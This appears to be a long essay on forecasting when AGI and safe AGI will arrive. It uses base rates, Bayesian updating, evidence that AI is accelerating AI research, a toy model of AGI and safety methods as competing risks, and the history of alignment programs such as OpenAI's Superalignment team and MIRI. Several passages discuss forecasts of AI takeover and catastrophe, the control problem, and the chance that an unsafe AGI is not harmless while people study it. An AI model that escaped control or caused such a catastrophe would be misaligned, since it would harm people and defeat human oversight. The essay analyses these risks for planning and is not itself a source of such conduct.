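Some recent forecasts expected AI to advance far sooner than it did. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but in March 2026 the best AI systems were still far behind people on ARC-AGI-3.

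### Why forecasters make each error

Simon and Newell's evidence was a set of tasks that computers had already managed. Researchers tend to try the most promising tasks first, so early successes make the remaining tasks look easier than they are. Forecasters who give distant dates also get almost no feedback. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AGI would arrive within twenty years was not clearly wrong until 1990, and had probably done little to improve as a forecaster by then.

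Forecasters often predict AI progress too late because they expect little change, an assumption that works well on most other subjects. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. A forecaster who learns from such questions to expect little change will be badly wrong about AI. Some of the AI Digest forecasters similarly underestimated progress on Cybench because they reasoned about how hard the test seemed and didn't extend the trend in its scores.

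Forecasters can also make both errors when they judge a task's difficulty for machines by its difficulty for people. They call the mismatch Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. A computer's win at chess can make AGI look near, and a problem that great mathematicians have worked on for a century can look far out of a computer's reach. Mayland worried about the second mistake and said he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

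A forecaster can't fix both errors by moving the predicted date, because correcting for one makes the other worse. Armstrong advises widening the range instead, so that both early and late dates get some probability.

### What each error costs

A government that expects AGI too early may pay for preparation that nobody needs yet, or prepare for a kind of AI that researchers later abandon. Safety rules written in 1957 for programs that played checkers would be of little use now. A government that expects AGI too late may have nothing ready when it arrives.

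Which error costs more depends on how long preparation takes and how much it helps. Suppose a preparation program takes ten years and is useless until it is finished. Suppose also that starting now instead of in five years costs an extra $5 billion, and that being unprepared for AGI costs $500 billion. Starting now helps only if AGI arrives between ten and fifteen years from now, when the earlier program would be finished but the later one would not. It is therefore worthwhile if AGI has more than a 1 percent chance of arriving in those five years.

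Davidson's simple model, with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and 70 failures, gives a 1.3 percent chance of AGI in that period. Even a forecaster who uses only that low estimate should start now, although the chance is barely high enough to justify it. If being unprepared cost $200 billion, the chance would have to exceed 2.5 percent to justify starting now, so the same forecaster should wait. Someone who was sure that AGI would arrive within five years shouldn't pay for this program and should look for something that works sooner.

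The example leaves out what happens after a false alarm. People who have paid for preparation they didn't need may be less willing to pay again, even when the next warning is better founded. But a government can pause or shrink a program it started too early, whereas one that starts five years too late can't recover all of the lost time by spending more. Money can speed up some preparation, such as training inspectors, but it does much less to speed up research in which the next step depends on the results of the last one.

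## Combining a base rate with direct evidence

The 1.3 percent in that example doesn't take into account what AI systems can do. A forecaster can combine that evidence with the count of failed years through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. A 20 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4.

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the forecaster looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing that evidence if AGI comes by the stated date, divided by the chance of seeing it if AGI doesn't. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

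Davidson's simple model gives AGI a 2.6 percent chance of arriving between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036, or odds of about 1 to 37. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. The last column below starts from 4.6 percent, Davidson's broader estimate assuming AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

| Chance of AGI by 2036 after the evidence | Ratio needed from 2.6% | Ratio needed from 4.6% |
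|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 12 | 7 |
| 50% | 37 | 21 |
| 80% | 148 | 83 |
| 90% | 332 | 187 |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 37 would move someone from 50 percent to 97 percent. Two people who agree completely about the evidence can still end up with very different probabilities if they started with different ones.

### How fast Anthropic's research is going

The most discussed evidence of late 2026 is about AI's effect on AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal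 data on test scores, computing power and headcount.

The main measure was an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on these tasks reflects ability in the wider world.

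Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training, and the growth in computing power had not sped up. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in her simple model their own work has to speed up by the square of three, or nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her very uncertain estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

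Few forecasters expected this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated AI's contribution to the speedup at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had implied under a 4 percent chance of a contribution that large by November. Mowshowitz, who wasn't surprised himself, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

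A surprising result doesn't necessarily have a high likelihood ratio, because it may have been just as unlikely if AGI was near. Suppose such a speedup by 2026 had a 25 percent chance if AGI comes by 2036 and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. The first figure can't be close to 100 percent, since AGI could easily arrive in 2035 after a speedup that began in 2031. The likelihood ratio is 12.5, which raises the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6 to 25 percent.

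That calculation assumes the speedup is real. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the tests, and that it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

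Suppose METR had a 10 percent chance of reporting a speedup when there was none. The chance of seeing the report is then 32.5 percent if AGI comes by 2036 and 11.8 percent if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances falls from 12.5 to 2.8, and the estimate falls from 25 to 7 percent. If AGI doesn't come by 2036, real speedups of this size are so rare that most reports of them would be mistakes, so even a modest error rate makes the report much weaker evidence. The redactions therefore matter a great deal to an outside forecaster.

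No single result is likely to have a ratio of 37, but the results of 2026 together might. A forecaster could ask how likely it was that, by the end of this year, AI would help a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, finish nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks and noticeably speed up AI research. If the probability of all three is 75 percent in a world with AGI by 2036 and 2 percent in a world without it, the ratio is 37.5 and the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 is 50 percent. If the second probability is 10 percent, the estimate is only 17 percent.

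I wouldn't be confident in a figure as low as 2 percent. Machines have done astonishing things before when AGI was decades away, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take four to eight hours. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But earlier successes such as chess were narrow, and the breadth of what AI did this year is much harder to explain if AGI is still far off.

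### Counting the same fact twice

Judging the whole record at once also avoids the common mistake of counting the same evidence more than once. Three pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3.3 each have a combined ratio of 37 only if each would still have its ratio for someone who already knew the other two. Suppose the three are a puzzle score, a success rate on research tasks and a list of solved conjectures. All three improved partly because the same models got better. If that were the only reason, the second and third would add nothing, and the estimate would be 8 percent instead of 50.

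Lifland and colleagues forecast the date of a "Superhuman AI Researcher." They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's judgment about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
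| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the index of test scores | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Sometime in 2027 |

The closeness of the dates offers only limited reassurance, because the methods draw heavily on the same reports from Anthropic's staff and METR about roughly one year at one company. If those reports are misleading, most of the dates are wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but this isn't independent confirmation because METR wrote the review as part of the same investigation.

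A forecaster can also count the same fact twice, once in the prior and again as evidence. Davidson's estimate of 15 percent from computing power already assumes that computing will get 100 times cheaper by 2036 and that companies will spend far more on it. Raising that estimate because companies are building huge data centers counts the growth twice, unless the companies are building more than Davidson assumed. Davidson warns that a version of this mistake can happen earlier, when choosing the first-trial probability. A forecaster who chose it with fast-growing fields in mind has already allowed for growth, and should then give more weight to plain calendar years.

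The problem with computing power doesn't apply to METR's finding, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But a forecaster could still count the finding twice by increasing the number of trials to reflect the speedup and then applying a likelihood ratio for the same speedup. If research now goes twice as fast, for example, the ten years to 2036 might count as twenty trials, which raises the estimate from 2.6 to 5.1 percent.

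I think using the likelihood ratio is better than adding trials. Adding trials treats the speedup as if it only gave researchers more time, but an AI that can speed up its own development this much must already have some of the abilities that AGI needs.

### Giving weights to rival models

A forecaster may also be unsure which prior to start from. Davidson handles this by giving each candidate prior a starting weight, then multiplying that weight by the probability, under that prior, of what actually happened. In one of his examples, the forecaster begins in 1956 with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

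| First-trial probability | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Weight at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

Because the starting weights are equal, the new weights are the figures in the third column divided by their total. The new weights lower the average chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5 percent to 5.4 percent, mostly because 1 in 10 has lost so much weight. Extending the calculation to the end of 2026 changes the weights very little, to about 7, 36 and 57 percent, and with ten years left the average chance is 3.3 percent.

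Like the first-trial probability itself, the starting weights have to be what someone would have chosen in 1956, or the failures count twice.

Davidson uses the same method for the possibility that AGI can't be built. If AGI is impossible, 64 years without it were certain, so each year of failure adds weight to this hypothesis. How much it adds depends on the alternative. In the table, the starting weight is 20 percent on AGI being impossible, with the rest on a single first-trial probability.

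| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2036 if nobody had doubted it was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

In the bottom row, someone who thought AGI would be easy oddly ends up giving it a lower chance than someone who started at 1 in 50, because so many failures have nearly convinced them that it can't be done at all. Davidson thinks 64 years of failure shouldn't be that convincing, and takes this as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1 in 20.

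Direct evidence also affects the weight on "impossible." With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, a forecaster who looked only at the failures would give "impossible" a weight of about 24 percent at the end of 2026. If current AI capabilities are five times as likely in a world where AGI is possible as in one where it is impossible, that weight drops to about 6 percent.

Lifland and colleagues did something similar with their own, much more detailed model. They ran it many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs is February 2027. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

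Reweighting can mislead because it only compares the candidates on the list. If all of them made the actual result very unlikely, the right one may be missing. The runs that survived came from the few percent that had allowed for so large a speedup. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model and couldn't reach a strong conclusion, so February 2027 is much less certain than such a specific date suggests. They don't adopt it as their overall forecast either.

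### Forecasts from 2026

The forecasts that people published in 2026 differ enormously in how much they rely on direct evidence. They also forecast different things.

The slowest forecast is from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveyed its members from April 20 to May 11. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This definition requires more ability than a typical worker has, but allows the system to cost more than one.

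The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' figures imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. These figures allow for the 20 percent chance that there is no agreement this century. People will probably quote 2050 as the date when the experts expect AGI, which leaves out that chance. Davidson's simple model gives 3.4 percent by 2039. Raising that to 20 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 7, so the experts were already giving direct evidence a fair amount of weight.

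The experts may have given the direct evidence too little weight. The same survey asked about the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also answered about six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

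At the other extreme, Lifland and colleagues now consider a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. Their closest term to AGI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI," which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Davidson's simple model gives a 1 in 370 chance for the one remaining year, so their forecast requires a likelihood ratio of between 200 and 690, which leaves the base rate with almost no influence.

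Forecasts like this can change a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Eleven months later, the group moved its forecast sharply earlier. It is right to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but swings this large suggest that each forecast was less certain than it looked.

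Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They are calling for such a slowdown, so if they get one, a later date won't show that they were wrong.

Davidson built the best-known base rate for AGI, but he clearly doesn't think that forecasters should stop at it. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he calls the assessment a reason for a "strong update towards shorter timelines," because AI was speeding up research much more than he had expected and was also improving faster. He is less convinced than Lifland and colleagues that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. He doesn't give a new date.

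In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasting methods without endorsing a forecast. They define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work, in many fields, at least as well as people do. They report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey they had puts it in 2047. All three kinds of forecast now give earlier dates than they used to, and Sarma and colleagues think agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence.

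It does to some degree, but the methods aren't very independent, because the people who answer surveys, bet in markets and build models follow the same AI news and read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recognize a bigger problem. No AGI forecasts have been resolved yet, so nobody can check whether forecasters who say 50 percent are right half the time, or whether their likelihood ratios are accurate.

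They advise using forecasts as scenarios to plan for, and deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider. Their examples include AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Choosing such events early also lets a forecaster write down how likely each one is if AGI arrives by 2036 and if it doesn't, before knowing the result and being tempted to adjust the numbers.

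Combining a base rate with direct evidence only works if the forecast defines what it predicts. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, asks how anyone will score that prediction a year from now, since it doesn't define AGI.

### When to rely on the base rate

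A forecaster should rely mostly on the base rate when they know little about the present case and the process that produced the record hasn't changed. Someone forecasting AGI in 1956 was in that position. Epoch AI says Davidson's model assumes that we know almost nothing about how AI is developed.

Plenty of direct evidence isn't enough to outweigh the base rate. Kahneman's curriculum team had a year of its own work to judge by, but the teams that were slow or never finished had presumably made a similar start. That year's progress was about equally likely whether the book would take two years or eight, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the team should have stayed with Fox's figures.

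A forecaster should move away from the base rate when the present case has something that the failures lacked, or when the process has changed. Both were true of mathematical conjectures in 2026, and both now seem true of AI research. None of the 70 failed years before 2027 began with AI doing a large share of the work. So 2.6 percent is a poor final estimate for 2036, but a forecaster who starts there still needs strong evidence to reach 50 percent.

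A forecaster who is unsure which of the two approaches to trust can give weight to both and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a fast model, with a 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028, and a slow one, with a 1 percent chance. If 2027 ends without AGI, the weight on the fast model should fall from 50 to 26 percent. It should fall by much less if governments or companies deliberately slowed AI down that year, because the fast model's forecast assumed no such slowdown.

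## Why safe AGI needs a forecast of its own

Most forecasts of AGI cover safe and unsafe systems alike. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, give dates for AI that beats top experts, whether or not it does what its operators want. Adding a few years for safety work isn't enough to turn an AGI forecast into a forecast of safe AGI, because if AGI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe and does irreversible harm, people may never get to build the safe version. As long as AGI is possible and people keep trying, the chance that it has arrived rises toward 100 percent, but the chance that safe AGI has arrived can level off far below that.

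### Events that can prevent one another

Medical researchers often face this problem, because a patient who dies of one disease can't develop another. Statisticians call events that can prevent one another "competing risks."

Suppose 100 patients have a condition that can lead to cancer. In the first year, 10 develop cancer and 30 of the others die. In the second year, 6 of the remaining 60 develop cancer. In total, 16 of the 100 develop cancer, but the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which AI Impacts used for mathematical conjectures, gives 19 percent. It treats the 30 dead patients like conjectures that are still open, and so assumes that they would have developed cancer at the same rate as the survivors.

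The error can be large in real data. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) used records of 755 people with Fanconi anemia, an inherited disease that often leads to blood cancer. Of these, 120 developed blood cancer and 199 died without it. The ordinary estimate of the chance of blood cancer by age 40 was 47.8 percent, and accounting for the deaths lowered it to 31.8 percent. Among 305 women with breast cancer, only 25 died of something else, and the correction lowered the estimated 15-year death rate from breast cancer by just one point, to 17.6 percent.

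*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that people have read the ordinary estimate as the chance of an event in an ideal world without competing events. A forecast for safe AGI made by adding a few years to an AGI timeline similarly describes a world in which unsafe AGI never does lasting harm.

### A model with two rates

A toy model with made-up rates shows how much this matters. AGI arrives at a constant rate of a = 1/10 a year, so it takes ten years on average. Adequate safety methods arrive independently at a constant rate of s = 1/30 a year, so they take thirty years on average. AGI is safe if the methods arrive first and causes an irreversible catastrophe otherwise.

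Since AGI's rate is three times as high, AGI comes first three times out of four. The chance that safety comes first is

s/(a + s) = 25 percent

The chance that safe AGI has arrived within t years is

(1 − e^(−at)) − (a/(a + s))(1 − e^(−(a + s)t))

The first part is the chance that AGI of any kind has arrived within t years. The second part subtracts the chance that it came too early. That chance is the probability that at least one of the two events has happened within t years, 1 − e^(−(a + s)t), multiplied by the probability that AGI came first, a/(a + s). For ten years, the formula gives 63 percent minus 55 percent, or 8 percent.

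| Years | AGI of any kind | Unsafe AGI | Safe AGI | AGI and safety methods both finished, ignoring the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 55% | 8% | 18% |
| 20 | 86% | 70% | 17% | 42% |
| 30 | 95% | 74% | 21% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 75% | 24% | 81% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 75% | 25% | 96% |

The figures in the last column are calculated as if safety were one more subgoal that researchers could reach in any order, as in Davidson's conjunctive model. They are about twice as high as they should be after ten years and almost four times as high after a century.

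When safe AGI arrives in this model, it takes 17.5 years on average, 7.5 for the safety methods and another 10 for AGI. The methods come quickly in these cases because when they are slow, AGI usually comes first. Quoting 17.5 years without the 25 percent chance that safe AGI arrives at all would ignore the failures, like interviewing only the curriculum teams that finished their books.

Few people have published separate dates for safety. *Safety timelines*, a 2022 post about the plans of the group Apart Research, describes a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard. Very few had worked out when they expected someone to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, and those few gave dates no later than 2037. The post took 2037 as the median, with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared random dates from that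 distribution with random dates from a public forecast of AGI. Alignment came before AGI in 59 percent of the comparisons.

The post calls its distribution illustrative, and other forecasters were much more pessimistic. *AI safety and timelines*, an essay on the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that in April 2022 the site's users gave a 10 percent chance that someone would solve the control problem before the first AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other ways to keep an AI in check. The forecast on the question's page, *Will the control problem be solved*, has since fallen to 1 percent.

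### Changing the assumptions

The toy model assumes that the two dates are independent. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that nobody can test this assumption for competing events, because after a patient dies, the date of the other event stays unknown. Forecasters of safe AGI have the same problem and only one history to learn from. They can still check how much the answer changes when they vary an assumption.

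| Change to the model | Chance that safe AGI ever arrives |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| AI doubles both rates | 25% |
| AI doubles only the rate for AGI | 14% |
| AI triples only the rate for safety | 50% |
| Half of the AGIs built without adequate methods are safe by luck | 63% |
| Developers hold back a finished AGI for up to five years while safety work continues | 37% |
| People recover from half of the early failures and try again | 40% |
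| Nobody can finish the safety methods until AGI exists | 0% |

If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, safe AGI is no more likely in the end but comes sooner, and its chance of arriving within ten years rises from 8 to 17 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that safety researchers get much more done with current AI than they could with earlier systems. Gan adds that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. Safety research may also speed up less than other AI research, because the doubling that METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, and it is often hard to specify what would count as a safe system.

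Safety also comes in degrees. In the model in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the chance that launching AI ends in catastrophe falls gradually as safety work advances. In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later risk by 8.3 percent, which halves it in about eight months. Gan fitted the 8.3 percent figure to another group's judgments.

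Making safety gradual has little effect on the toy model's result. If launching AGI today would certainly end in catastrophe, and this risk shrinks at a rate of 1/30 a year, the chance that AGI turns out safe is still 25 percent. The starting risk matters much more. If it were only 40 percent, the chance of safe AGI would be 70 percent.

AGI could also be safe by luck, and many forecasters seem to expect this. Metaculus users give a 1 percent chance that the control problem is solved in time, yet a forecast listed beside will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (2024) gives a 1.8 percent chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Most of the site's users evidently don't expect AGI without a solution to cause extinction, though the two questions may define AGI differently. Extinction is also only the worst kind of catastrophe. In April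 2022 the site's users gave a 41 percent chance that the outcome of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would not be positive. Estimates elsewhere vary widely. Gan's scenario borrows a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from AI Futures Project, but also mentions a forecasting group's 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

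Developers might finish an AGI and wait before releasing it. Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today, finds that it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In the toy model, a two-year wait at the old rate of safety research raises the chance of safe AGI only from 25 to 30 percent. If the finished AGI made safety research ten times faster, the same wait would raise it to 61 percent. This assumes that the AGI is harmless while people study it, but an unsafe AGI may not be.

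Competition makes waiting harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk it adds. The race takes 18 months, but it would take 69 if the labs followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals only partly match it. These numbers also come from an illustrative scenario, but the incentive to race doesn't depend on the exact figures.

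People could also change the rates deliberately. Proposals such as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence by about a decade. If AGI took forty years on average instead of ten, the chance of safe AGI in the toy model would rise from 25 to 57 percent. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that delay also gives other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, more time to happen. If these disasters were added as a third competing risk, with a 1 in 500 chance per year of permanently ending the effort, the chance of safe AGI would drop from 57 to 51 percent.

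Whether safe AGI needs a separate forecast depends mostly on whether people can recover from early failures. If they could recover from every failure, they could keep trying until they succeeded, and the forecast for safe AGI would be the AGI forecast with a later date. If they can recover from nine in ten failures, the chance that safe AGI ever arrives is 77 percent.

*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Without retries, even three hundred years would probably end in agreement on a wrong answer. Scientists believed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, and they gave up the idea only when observations contradicted it. With superintelligence, the first observation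 to contradict a wrong answer would be a failure that killed everyone, so on this view extra time barely helps.

The argument is strongest if researchers can learn little about stronger systems from the failures of weaker ones. If those lessons carry over, researchers can make and correct some of their mistakes before AGI. They may also have some time to try again between AGI and superintelligence. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 28 months from a loosely defined "weak" AGI to superintelligence, with a range from under 9 months to almost ten years.

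### Knowing that the milestone has been reached

People who disagree about whether a system is AGI can at least test it on tasks, but no similar test can show that it will never cause a catastrophe. Suppose an AGI has a 1 percent chance of causing one each year. It would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through its first ten years without one, and everyone might then reasonably call it safe. Yet it would more likely than not cause a catastrophe within seventy years. Running a million copies wouldn't settle the question much faster, because they would share the same flaws and might all fail in the same rare situation.

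A forecast therefore needs a rule for how long to wait before counting an AGI as safe. One possible rule counts an AGI as safe if it follows its operators' intentions and causes no catastrophe in its first five years. Under this rule, nobody could confirm until 2041 that an AGI built in 2036 was safe, and an AGI that met the conditions only by luck would still count as safe.

*Safety timelines* suggests a rule that people could apply before building anything. Fifteen recognized experts would judge whether advanced AI built with a proposed method would improve human life if released within the next five years, barring malicious use. The method would pass if their average confidence exceeded a threshold such as 75, 85 or 95 percent. This gives a forecaster a definite date, but it is the date the experts become convinced, and they could all be wrong.

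A reliable test for misalignment would be better than a panel. *AI risk microdynamics survey* includes the argument that such a test may be very hard to develop before AGI, because researchers progress much faster when they can try things on real systems. The tools for the test would probably also help solve alignment, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the two as independent.

The choice of rule also determines which past cases are comparable. Under the five-year rule, a forecaster could look at how often new technologies got through their first years without a disaster. Nuclear power stations, which began supplying electricity in the 1950s, would pass a five-year test but fail a forty-year one because of Chernobyl in 1986. If the rule demands a mathematical proof of safety, the comparable cases are conjectures. At the old rate of solving them, 0.59 percent a year, safety would come before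 AGI in the toy model only 6 percent of the time. In 2026 AI helped solve two of the six Millennium problems that were still open, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. At that rate, one in three a year, safety would come first 77 percent of the time. But someone would first have to state safety as precisely as a conjecture, and nobody knows how long that would take.

A commenter on *Safety timelines* proposed a rule between these extremes, which is to collect research proposals that resemble alignment in funding and in how mathematical or applied they are, and check how long the work took. Public records of government research grants could supply the cases, including the failures. The commenter thought one grant would resemble one part of the alignment problem more than the whole field, so the forecaster would also have to estimate how strongly progress on the parts is correlated.

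Safe AGI also looks more likely under a stricter definition of AGI. Metaculus's mid-2026 medians were September 2027 for a looser definition and November 2030 for a stricter one. A system that meets only the looser definition could cause a catastrophe in 2028, after which nobody might ever build safe AGI. That risk is easy to miss under the stricter definition, which seems to give safety researchers three more years.

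## The record of attempts to make AI safe

In the toy model, safety methods took thirty years on average, but that figure was made up. A forecaster can't replace it with data on how long people took to make earlier AGIs safe, because the reference class for safe AGI has no finished cases. No AGI exists yet, unless Jensen Huang is right that the first has arrived. The closest substitutes are a few research programs that aimed at safe AGI, some results on smaller safety problems, and the history of other dangerous technologies, though none of these passes every test of a good reference class.

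### Programs that closed

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team with an unusually clear goal, which was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, or by July 2027. The company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then scale up its work with huge amounts of computing power. The team would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced machine learning and safety researchers, a test much like the fifteen-expert panel in *Safety timelines*. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work."

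OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI did not say whether the problem was too hard. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products."

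The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Karnofsky criticized in 2012 under its earlier name, published a technical agenda with no deadline in 2014. MIRI wanted a theory of how to build a very capable AI that people could understand and correct, and it divided this goal into problems such as how an AI should reason about a world that contains it. It made real progress on at least one of these problems in 2016, when its researchers found a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2017 it began a second, mostly unpublished line of research. At the end of 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that this work had largely failed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment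 research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

A forecaster can count Superalignment the way AI Impacts counted open conjectures. The team worked for ten months without success and then dropped out of the record, so it adds ten months of failure rather than four years. This method assumes that cases don't drop out because they are going badly. If Fortune's sources are right that the team didn't get its resources, the assumption roughly holds for Superalignment, since such a team may close whether its problem is easy or hard. The assumption fails for MIRI, whose leaders changed course because they had lost hope. MIRI's verdict is therefore better evidence that the problem is hard, though it covers only the approaches MIRI tried.

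Superalignment lasted ten months, and six years passed between MIRI's agenda and Soares's verdict, which makes about seven program-years without success. If a program had a 1 in 3 chance of succeeding each year, seven failures in a row would happen about one time in seventeen, so the record is fairly good evidence against rates that high. But seven failures are 79 percent likely at the toy model's rate of 1 in 30 and almost certain at 1 in 3,000, so the record barely helps to choose between those two rates.

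Calendar years also overstate how hard people have tried. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were roughly 300 alignment researchers in 2023, against 100,000 people in machine learning. If 300 people worked for ten years, a thousand people could then double the total research in three. By Davidson's measure, which counts each 1 percent increase in total research as a trial, that doubling would add about seventy trials.

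Research sometimes continues after a program ends. Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic, where he still wants to build an automated alignment researcher.

### Goals that changed

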